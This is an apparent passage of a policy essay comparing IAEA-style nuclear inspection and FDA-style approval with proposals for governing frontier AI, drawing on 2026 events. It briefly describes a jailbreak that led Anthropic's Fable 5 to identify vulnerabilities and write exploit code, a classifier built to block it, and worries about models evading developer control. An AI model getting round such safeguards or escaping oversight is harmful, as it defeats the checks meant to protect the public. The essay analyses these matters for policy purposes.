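Inspectors can count the fuel assemblies in an ordinary power reactor, and a missing one is obvious. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, is much harder to check because the material is a liquid or a powder and every measurement has some error.

Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If the operator of a plant that size can measure the yearly flow to within 1%, the figure the IAEA expects for plutonium at such a plant, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The missing 10 kg in the example above would be enough for a bomb, but it is well within the range of ordinary error.

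The agency can prove little from the books alone. Suppose the 80 kg is one standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results scatter, and the agency will tolerate a false alarm one year in twenty. It should then raise an alarm when at least 132 kg is missing on paper. If somebody takes 8 kg, the chance of an alarm rises from 5% to about 6%. A thief would have to take about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, for the agency to have a 95% chance of catching the theft.

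Measuring more often helps, because the same plant handles only about 667 kg in a month, and 1% of that is under 7 kg. A thief who took 8 kg in one month would set off the alarm about a third of the time. But a patient thief could take a few hundred grams each month. If the scales always err in the same direction, the monthly errors also add up to the same 80 kg by the end of the year.

By 1994 the accounts of a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai in Japan showed a gap of about 70 kg, nearly nine significant quantities, although no one had stolen any. Most of the missing plutonium was dust that had settled inside the equipment, and the operator needed about two years and a costly clean-up to recover it.

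Cameras can show that nobody carried a container out through a particular door, even though they can't weigh plutonium. A thief who could hide the loss of 8 kg in the measurement error would still have to get the plutonium past the cameras, the seals and the radiation detectors at the exits. Similarly, inspectors can enforce a limit on AI that is far finer than any one measurement can detect if they combine methods that fail in different ways.

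### The agency's record

The IAEA was slow to become the inspectorate that people now want to copy. Governments founded it in 1957, mainly to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and its early safeguards applied mostly to individual reactors and fuel that a supplier had sold on condition of inspection. The agency finished its model agreement for inspecting all of a country's nuclear material only in the early 1970s, after the NPT had created an obligation to accept such inspections. By then, France and China had tested their first bombs, in 1960 and 1964. An AI agency founded now that took as long would start full inspections around 2040.

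Routine inspections under the model agreement covered only what a state declared, a serious weakness that Iraq exploited. Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found all the declared reactor fuel in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they uncovered a secret enrichment programme that employed thousands of people. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

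The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that requires a state to declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and can take samples in places where no nuclear material has been declared. About 140 states now apply the protocol. A state that wants to hide something can refuse to sign, but refusing makes other governments suspicious.

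South Africa is the best example of inspection working. It had secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, joined the NPT in 1991 and admitted to the programme in 1993. Working with a government that wanted them to succeed, inspectors compared years of production records with the remaining uranium and found no sign that South Africa had kept any back.

North Korea did not want the inspectors to succeed. In 1992 it declared that it had separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, and the proportions of the two in the agency's samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times. The agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the NPT. It then suspended its withdrawal, and a 1994 deal with the United States froze its reactor for eight years. After the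 deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the treaty the following month and tested a bomb in October 2006.

The inspectors did excellent detection work, catching the false declaration within months and giving other governments 13 years' warning before the test. Those governments negotiated, imposed sanctions and made offers, but none of this stopped the bomb. Inspectors detect and report violations, and governments are responsible for the response.

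### Iran since the 2025 war

The dispute over Iran shows the same limit. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board declared that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, the United States joined in, and Iran then shut inspectors out of the bombed sites. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, announced inspections in June 2026, but they had not taken place by late November.

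The agency's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, from the day the war began, was 440.9 kg, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), and the agency cannot establish the stockpile's current amount, form or location. At Iran's enrichment level of up to 60%, 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

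In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the step as largely symbolic, since China and Russia can veto sanctions. Grossi asked for access again at a Council meeting on 27 October and said Iran was legally obliged to grant it.

Iran told the IAEA in 2025 about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, but has never let inspectors see it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quoted a confidential agency report of 13 November about the plant. The agency doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). Iran declared this plant, unlike Iraq, which had concealed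 its enrichment work, but inspectors can conclude very little in either case.

At a Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that inspectors had worked only at the undamaged Bushehr power plant during the previous quarter, and that Iran cited security concerns and an American reward offer for nuclear information.

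Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible for the lost monitoring was blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Press TV is an Iranian state outlet, and Iran's legal duty to admit inspectors did not end with the bombing. But the complaint points to a problem for any inspection regime. A state that tells inspectors where its most valuable sites are may worry that its enemies will learn the locations too. If those enemies then attack the sites, other states will remember the attack when they are asked to list their data centres.

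### The argument from rivalry

The strongest reason to want inspection, though the nuclear record might seem a discouraging basis for an AI treaty, is that rivals who would both prefer to be careful will hold back only if they can check on each other. Restraint is unsafe for either country if the other does not share it. The Lowy Institute warned that without verification, each party to an agreement has a reason to assume the worst of the others and cheat in turn.

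In an example with invented scores, two countries must each decide whether to race ahead with a dangerous kind of AI or hold back. Each scores 10 if both hold back and 0 if both race. If only one holds back, it scores −20 and its rival scores 8. Both do best when both hold back. But if a country thinks there is a probability p that its rival will hold back, its average score is 10p − 20(1 − p) if it holds back and 8p if it races. It should hold back only if p is above about 91%, and few governments have ever been that sure of a rival.

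If inspectors would catch a cheating rival early, the country that held back could restart its own programme. It would then lose 4 instead of 20 from being deceived, and would need to be only 67% confident that its rival will hold back. The inspectors would also be watching this country. If they would catch it too, and its rival would respond, racing alone might be worth only 3 instead of 8. The country should then hold back if it thinks there is at least a 36% chance that its rival will, so inspection makes restraint sensible even between countries that barely trust each other.

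The result assumes that inspectors report a violation before the rival finishes, since a later report is no use to the country that waited. It also assumes that somebody responds. Suppose a government values winning the race alone at 12, more than it values mutual restraint. Without inspection, it would not hold back, however confident it was that its rival would do so. Inspection can change its mind only if being caught makes racing much less attractive. If a cheat is caught and nothing happens, as North Korea might reasonably have expected, inspection has changed very little.

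Rivals have inspected each other successfully. Argentina and Brazil both ran enrichment programmes outside international safeguards in the 1980s, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. In 1991 they set up a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants, and neither country built a weapon. The two had already begun to reconcile under civilian governments, so inspection probably did more to preserve trust than to create it.

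The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections even though they had little trust in each other. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The treaty lasted more than 30 years, ending in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of building a missile that the treaty banned.

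These cases fit the argument from rivalry better than the IAEA does. The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons, and those states accept IAEA inspections only at civilian sites that they choose to offer. The five include the United States and China, the leading countries in AI. An AI agency with the same rules could therefore inspect the two countries whose rivalry matters most only where they allowed it. To address that rivalry, the agency would have to send inspectors to American and Chinese data centres from the beginning, which is much more ambitious than copying the IAEA.

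### What supporters asked for in 2026

Sam Altman has repeated the IAEA comparison many times since OpenAI's 2023 proposal. The Star's *OpenAI CEO suggests international agency like UN's nuclear watchdog could oversee AI* (2023) reported that he raised it in Abu Dhabi that June. In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that an organisation like the IAEA could coordinate AI regulation, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026).

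In July, in the Financial Times, Altman proposed a different arrangement, a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) noted that the IAEA was now only one of Altman's precedents, alongside aviation safety rules and international financial standards. The NPT also offers access in return for compliance, promising help with peaceful nuclear energy to countries that forgo nuclear weapons. Offering access to AI gives poorer countries a reason to join, but it would do less to attract China, which has its own AI models.

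On 23 September 2026 Altman spoke to the UN Security Council at a meeting France had called. He argued that companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026) reports that he wanted common standards for testing models, assessing risks and preserving human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also asked for rapid incident reports and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. According to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), he told the Council that countries that compete and "don't always like each other very much" had come together over powerful technologies before and should do so again.

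Common standards would give inspectors something to check, but they don't create an inspectorate. The IAEA, for example, publishes safety standards for nuclear plants, but these are only recommendations for most national activities, because each state regulates the safety of its own reactors. Separate agreements require states to accept inspection of their nuclear material. An international body that published AI safety standards and left countries to apply them would resemble only the non-binding part of the IAEA's work.

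Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the same UN Security Council meeting that countries should agree not to let AI build biological weapons and should work out how to verify what models can do. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) also reports how several governments reacted. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the atom at the start of the nuclear age. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, wanted a single set of global standards and promised to put the subject at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

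Both Altman and Amodei said that their companies would slow down if they saw a threat. Yet ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) pointed out that both companies had released new models in the week after their CEOs first called for the industry to "pace the frontier". The releases may have been safe, but outsiders could not tell whether either company was holding anything back, nor could the companies tell this about each other. Competitors, whether companies or countries, have more reason to trust a promise to slow down if they can check it.

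Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described the most complete set of institutions. In a 2023 interview with the Guardian, he suggested starting with a scientific panel like the one on climate change, followed by an international research centre for AI safety modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the IAEA to audit AI projects. In early 2025 he proposed a combination of a joint research effort to build advanced AI, an inspectorate to watch for unsafe projects elsewhere, and a body like the UN to help decide how to use the results. The order he suggested in 2023 makes sense, because inspectors need a scientific consensus on what is dangerous before they can look for it. But if AI develops as fast as he expects, there may not be time to build the institutions one after another.

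In an AFP interview, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026), Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga had nominated for UN secretary-general, called for the world to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. In a longer version, Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she called an agreement between the United States and China essential and said she wanted the two to cooperate instead of competing. She admitted that the Security Council was paralysed, but did not commit to changing which five countries hold a veto. This leaves a large gap in her plan, because a serious violation under the nuclear system goes to the Council, where the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves.

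For now the American government rejects global regulation of AI. Trump told the UN General Assembly so on 22 September and said the United States would keep its lead over China. The next day the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason for a new global governance structure. China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

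Trump's position makes sense if the United States can stay ahead and values its lead more than mutual restraint, as in the example above where winning alone is worth 12. A country in that position gains from inspection only if it has reason to fear the race itself, for instance because the winner might lose control of what it builds. China can also support inspection more easily while the United States refuses, since nobody has yet asked to inspect a Chinese data centre. The two governments have at least discussed a smaller step. Borenstein and Peltz reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had mentioned a possible system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

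### Two objections and the replies

Grossi, who runs the IAEA, does not want a similar agency for AI, though advocates of AI inspection take his agency as their model. In July 2026 he told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He argued that the world of algorithms was so complex that it was almost impossible to grasp what was happening in Russia, China and the United States, and he asked how anyone could put all of that in one bag and pretend to be governing it. He preferred a practical approach with some common criteria, and wanted to work with the leading companies, as the IAEA works with Russia's nuclear company Rosatom, to obtain certain minimum guarantees.

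Grossi knows more about running an inspectorate than almost anyone else in the debate, so the objection deserves weight. He also had a personal reason for caution. Arab News' *Who are the candidates running for UN secretary-general?* (2026) lists both him and A-Baki as candidates for the post, and the United States, Russia and China can each veto a candidate.

The best reply to Grossi is that his own agency, the IAEA, never tried to govern everything nuclear. Nuclear physics is complicated too, but the IAEA tracks only a short list of materials through a limited number of places. An AI agency could similarly ignore nearly all algorithms and monitor only the largest training runs, which need enormous data centres. This reply works only if the greatest dangers come from those runs. If small models become nearly as dangerous, Grossi will have been right. His alternative is also closer to the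 supporters' position than it first appears, since common criteria and minimum guarantees from leading companies are much of what Altman requested in September. They disagree mainly about whether anybody should be able to check those guarantees even when a company or government objects.

Kozyulin, the researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's academy, went further, telling Lenta.ru in October that a comprehensive ban would be "technically practically impossible" to verify. He said this was because advanced AI work may be highly secret, and because the technology has a huge number of users, spreads quickly and can be built into many other systems. Much of it, he said, also has both civilian and military uses. He added that the Pentagon's attitude would matter a great deal, because the American military understands how hard AI is to control.

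The point about dual use is the weakest, because enrichment plants are also dual-use. Their centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, which is why safeguards exist. The number of users matters for a ban on AI in general but much less for a limit on training, which only a few organisations can do at the largest scale. The Lowy Institute gives the example of a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a new model. The institute cites early research in which patterns of electricity use helped to distinguish training from other computing, though nobody has yet shown that such methods would work against a government determined to cheat.

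Kozyulin's argument about speed of spread is stronger. Unlike stolen plutonium, a stolen model can be copied a thousand times within hours. Inspectors who monitor training cannot do much about copies that already exist, so inspection would have to begin before a dangerous model exists. This is a reason for starting inspections soon, but it doesn't show that a limit on future training would be impossible to verify.

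Secrecy may be the hardest of his objections to answer, because an inspector who understands a rival's training methods could take them back to their own country. SiliconANGLE adds that outsiders can see little of what goes on inside a data centre. Nuclear plants also hold commercial secrets, and they were closed to outsiders until governments agreed to open them. The Additional Protocol lets a state cover sensitive equipment during a visit as long as inspectors can still check what they came to check.

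The choice of inspectors can also help. The Lowy Institute proposes that Australia develop expertise in verification, because it has no leading AI company to favour and no frontier programme that could use a rival's secrets. It concedes that China would hardly see an American ally as neutral. A mixed team might solve that. The IAEA already lets states reject individual inspectors they distrust, although its Board can take up repeated refusals.

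Australia's role in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the institute's main precedent. When negotiations stalled in 1996, Australia took the text directly to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. The treaty has never entered into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. But its members still built the monitoring network, with 21 of the stations in Australia, and it detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Governments could develop and test AI inspection methods in the same way, at data centres whose owners volunteer, before the United States and China agree on what inspectors should enforce.

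## The case against both, and the American experience of 2026

Supporters of approval and of inspection both want an outside body that can delay AI development. Their critics answer that delay also does harm, and that whoever can impose it may abuse the power. Until recently, the best evidence for these objections came from medicine. In June 2026, the US government ordered one frontier model off the market and had another delayed, although no approval law existed. The objections can now be checked against evidence from AI as well.

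### The cost of delay

Critics of the FDA often cite propranolol, an early beta blocker. It reached American patients three years after Europeans, and the FDA took most of another decade to approve it for high blood pressure. The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites estimates that delays to beta blockers cost thousands of lives a year. These estimates depend heavily on guesses about how many patients would have taken the drugs. But officials do have an incentive to be too cautious, because they can expect headlines and hearings if they approve a harmful drug, while the families of patients who die waiting for a good one seldom learn that it could have helped.

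Delay could do more harm with AI than with drugs. Delaying a heart drug hurts people with heart disease, but delaying a general-purpose model withholds every use of it at once, from reading medical scans to finding security flaws in a hospital's software. The essay also contrasts the 10 to 15 years that a drug typically takes from discovery to registration with AI models that are released and superseded within 10 to 15 months. This is a little unfair to the FDA, because research and trials take up most of those years. Still, even a review of six months to a year, which is normal for the FDA, would use up most of a model's useful life.

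The best measurement of what faster review is worth comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees, hire more reviewers with the money and work to deadlines. Review times fell from about two years to about one. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the quicker access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that the faster process caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life, a deliberately harsh figure that blames it for all the harm done by drugs that went through it and that companies later withdrew as unsafe.

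So delay does lead to deaths, and reducing it was well worth it. But Congress sped up reviews by paying for more reviewers, and companies still had to show that their drugs were safe and effective. The study is good evidence for a well-staffed veto with deadlines, but it doesn't support abolishing the veto. Deadlines also carry risks. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed their data.

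With AI, the result depends much more on the worst case. Suppose a new model is worth $3 billion a month more to the public than the models already on sale, so a two-month review costs $6 billion. The review pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than 0.6 percentage points. Anyone who thinks the chance was never that high, or that the tests could not detect the danger, should oppose the review. The disagreement about delay is mostly about how likely the disaster is and how likely the tests are to detect the danger, and nobody has measured either.

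The example counts only the new model's advantage over existing ones. This matters because customers can keep using the old model during a review, while a patient with an untreatable disease has no alternative.

### Large firms and political favour

Big companies can afford lawyers and survive a postponed launch more easily than a start-up or a university laboratory can. Medicine only partly supports this claim. The FDA's fee for reviewing a new drug is over $4 million, but a small company can have it waived on its first application, and small companies discover many of the new drugs. They often can't afford the large final trials, so they sell or license the drug to a bigger firm. Frontier AI is already too expensive for most start-ups, and a compute threshold would exempt them anyway. The greater risk is probably that the leading companies help write the rules and shape them around their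 own products.

A veto can also serve political ends when a product is controversial. In 2011 the FDA was ready to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive, Plan B One-Step, without a prescription, but the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the agency. In 2013 a federal judge called her decision "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent" and ordered the FDA to lift the restrictions. The case shows why written reasons and a right to sue matter, since the judge could compare Sebelius's explanation with the agency's own evidence.

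American law raises a further difficulty, because AI models produce text and courts are very reluctant to let officials stop speech before publication. Lawyers call this prior restraint. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably does not protect a model's weights, but they still class limits on publishing a model, or on giving customers online access to it, as a prior restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, go promptly to court and carry the burden of proof there. If judges applied that rule to AI models, the government would have to prove danger, and approval would lose the feature its supporters value most, the developer's duty to prove safety.

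### Spies and a very powerful agency

Inspections have been used for spying before. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, and the UN replaced the inspection commission later that year. The risk would be greater with AI, because a dishonest inspector with access to a model's weights could copy the entire product, which an inspector at an enrichment plant cannot do.

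Critics also worry that the inspecting body could abuse its power. An agency that can only report what it finds, like the IAEA, has little power to abuse, but OpenAI's 2023 proposal would also have let its international authority restrict the deployment of AI systems. The few projects that such an agency permitted would own the most capable AI in the world, and any government that dominated its board could obstruct rivals while sparing its own companies. The Soviet Union had a similar fear in 1946, when it rejected an American proposal for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. It expected the United States and its allies to control the authority.

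This leaves designers of an inspection regime with a difficult choice about how much power to give the agency. An agency with no power to halt work may be ignored, as the IAEA was in North Korea, but few governments would trust one with unlimited power to do so.

### The June order and the withdrawal of Fable

In the spring of 2026 the Trump administration could not decide how strictly to regulate AI. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering allowing the release of advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then played this down. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in late May the White House invited AI executives to the signing of an executive order, then abruptly postponed the signing.

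President Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed officials to design a classified test of AI models' ability to attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order also required safeguards against leaks by insiders and theft of intellectual property, so its drafters evidently saw that domestic reviewers, like foreign inspectors, could steal a model.

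Under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorised a mandatory licence. The legal site Just Security pointed out that the president could not have created one this way anyway, because that would require a law from Congress or an existing statutory power, and the order invoked none. But the clause did not stop officials from using their existing powers under other laws.

They did so ten days later. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations to use in defending computer systems. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and went on general sale. At 5:21 pm on 12 June the company received an export control directive barring every foreign national from both, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both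 models off for everyone.

The administration cited national security, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards with unusual instructions. The directive gave no details, Anthropic complained that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company had received only spoken evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It argued that such evidence did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard, if applied to everyone, would halt nearly all new releases.

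The evidence turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers who had gotten Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If this is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no uplift, meaning extra ability to do harm beyond what other available help provides. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and the government never published an analysis that would let outsiders check it.

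Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks suspicious requests. It stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after it disappeared. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to assign staff to help with testing.

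### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

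OpenAI had planned to stagger GPT-5.6's release but had not expected the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company complied on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks.

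The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model while OpenAI's engineers waited in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given a "green light", a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing "rest entirely with the companies". The official added that the June order barred mandatory licensing. That overstates the order, which states only that one of its sections does not itself authorise licensing. After what had happened to Fable, refusing would have been very risky for OpenAI.

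Neither delay was long by the FDA's standards. Other models, including Anthropic's older ones, stayed on sale throughout, so most users just had to use a very good model instead of a slightly better one for two or three weeks. Businesses that had built Fable into their work were worse off, because they lost access to it without warning. Postponing a launch does much less harm than recalling a product already in use, so any checks should come early.

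### A rulebook that few people have read

Officials met the order's 60-day deadline for the voluntary framework but declined to publish it. One official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily share things widely just because they were unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

Some of the framework's contents leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that it covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that posed a national security risk, although a person familiar with the briefing said that it did not clearly define either criterion. Companies would hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, during which it would be kept in a high-security environment and the company's own employees would apparently have limited access. This would partly close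 the gap that many approval proposals leave around internal use.

The framework reportedly exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Nolan noted that this exemption left the Chinese models that worried Washington most outside the framework. Smaller American developers disagreed about whether the exemption helped them. It spared them a review, but customers might come to prefer a closed model that looked government-approved.

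The White House had previewed the document for selected technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that in September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked for the document to be published, arguing that secrecy favoured the largest firms. This is better evidence for the argument about large firms than anything in the FDA's fee schedule, because a start-up can read the FDA's rules before deciding whether to develop a drug but could not read the White House document.

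On 29 September Trump and leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a two-page accord. Under its terms, each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and make an independent committee of its board responsible for getting problems fixed (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord created no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. He also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

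The review framework was still secret in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote that outsiders did not know, among other things, whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable before its launch, so a ban on sharing would block one of the few existing forms of international checking.

### Is an informal veto worse than a legal one?

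The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, dislikes the FDA and opposes copying it for AI. Yet *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), published on Cato's website, argues that the administration's system may be worse. When Congress creates a regulator, it sets the limits of the regulator's power, and the regulator has to tie its decisions to specific risks, publish its reasons and allow appeals. In June Anthropic had none of these protections. It could not have known what standard Fable had to meet, or that export controls were a possible penalty, and it got the model back through private negotiation. Londoño calls the result a licensing system in disguise and wants Congress to replace it with clear rules that apply only to significant risks.

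People with very different politics reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June order a licensing regime that was involuntary in practice, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress made the same complaint about the later framework. Anthropic itself said publicly on the night of the directive that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

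The suspicion of political motives is harder to settle. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic then received a binding order three days after launching a model, whereas OpenAI received a request before its launch. But the government also restricted OpenAI's model, though it had no similar dispute with that company, which fits the official explanation that it acted because of the models' capabilities. And Anthropic had already launched its model, so officials could no longer ask it to wait. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the order was a security decision or retaliation, and companies may conclude that refusing the government has consequences.

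The government has a reasonable defence of acting informally. If a model might help people to break into power stations, officials cannot wait two years for Congress to pass a law, and a published test could show attackers what to look for. The informal process was also fast. But officials could act quickly and keep particular vulnerabilities secret while still giving written reasons, working to a deadline and answering to a court that can hear classified evidence. Londoño's comparison seems right about fairness, though it makes formal regulators look slightly better than they are, as the Plan B case shows.

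### What critics would do instead

One alternative is to let companies release what they like and make them pay for the damage. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims over its painkiller Vioxx, a sum large enough to worry any drug company, but this was eight years after the drug went on sale. Liability also does not deal with attacks that nobody can trace to a particular model, or fully cover damage that exceeds the company's assets. When insurers would not cover the worst nuclear accidents, Congress capped the industry's liability in 1957 but kept the licensing requirement.

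Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026, would let the government stop a model only by proving grave danger in court. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) puts the threshold at $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to about 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department would then take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model.

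The judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Under these rules the June directive would probably have failed, since spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak would have persuaded few judges. Critics thought Anthropic had overcorrected. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves, with no official standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete for business by making their audits as cheap and undemanding as they could.

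The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Hashim argued that this might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, though he praised the bill's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

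If a release can be stopped only with proof of danger, the public bears the risk of whatever evaluators don't know. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model would enable an attack costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, a hundred times the bill's threshold, but a judge who wanted to be convinced that the attack would happen could not stop the release. The judge would never hear about a danger that no evaluator had thought to test for.

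A July 2026 bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the government act after trouble starts. It would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency, such as a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for having no switch and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would define which companies, models and incidents the bill covers.

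A shutdown power causes almost no delay, because companies can release models freely until something goes wrong. But somebody has to notice the emergency, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice what its own agents were doing that summer. An order to one company also cannot stop others from running weights that the company has published or that a thief has copied. And if the agency defined an emergency loosely, a future administration could use the power much as this one used export controls.

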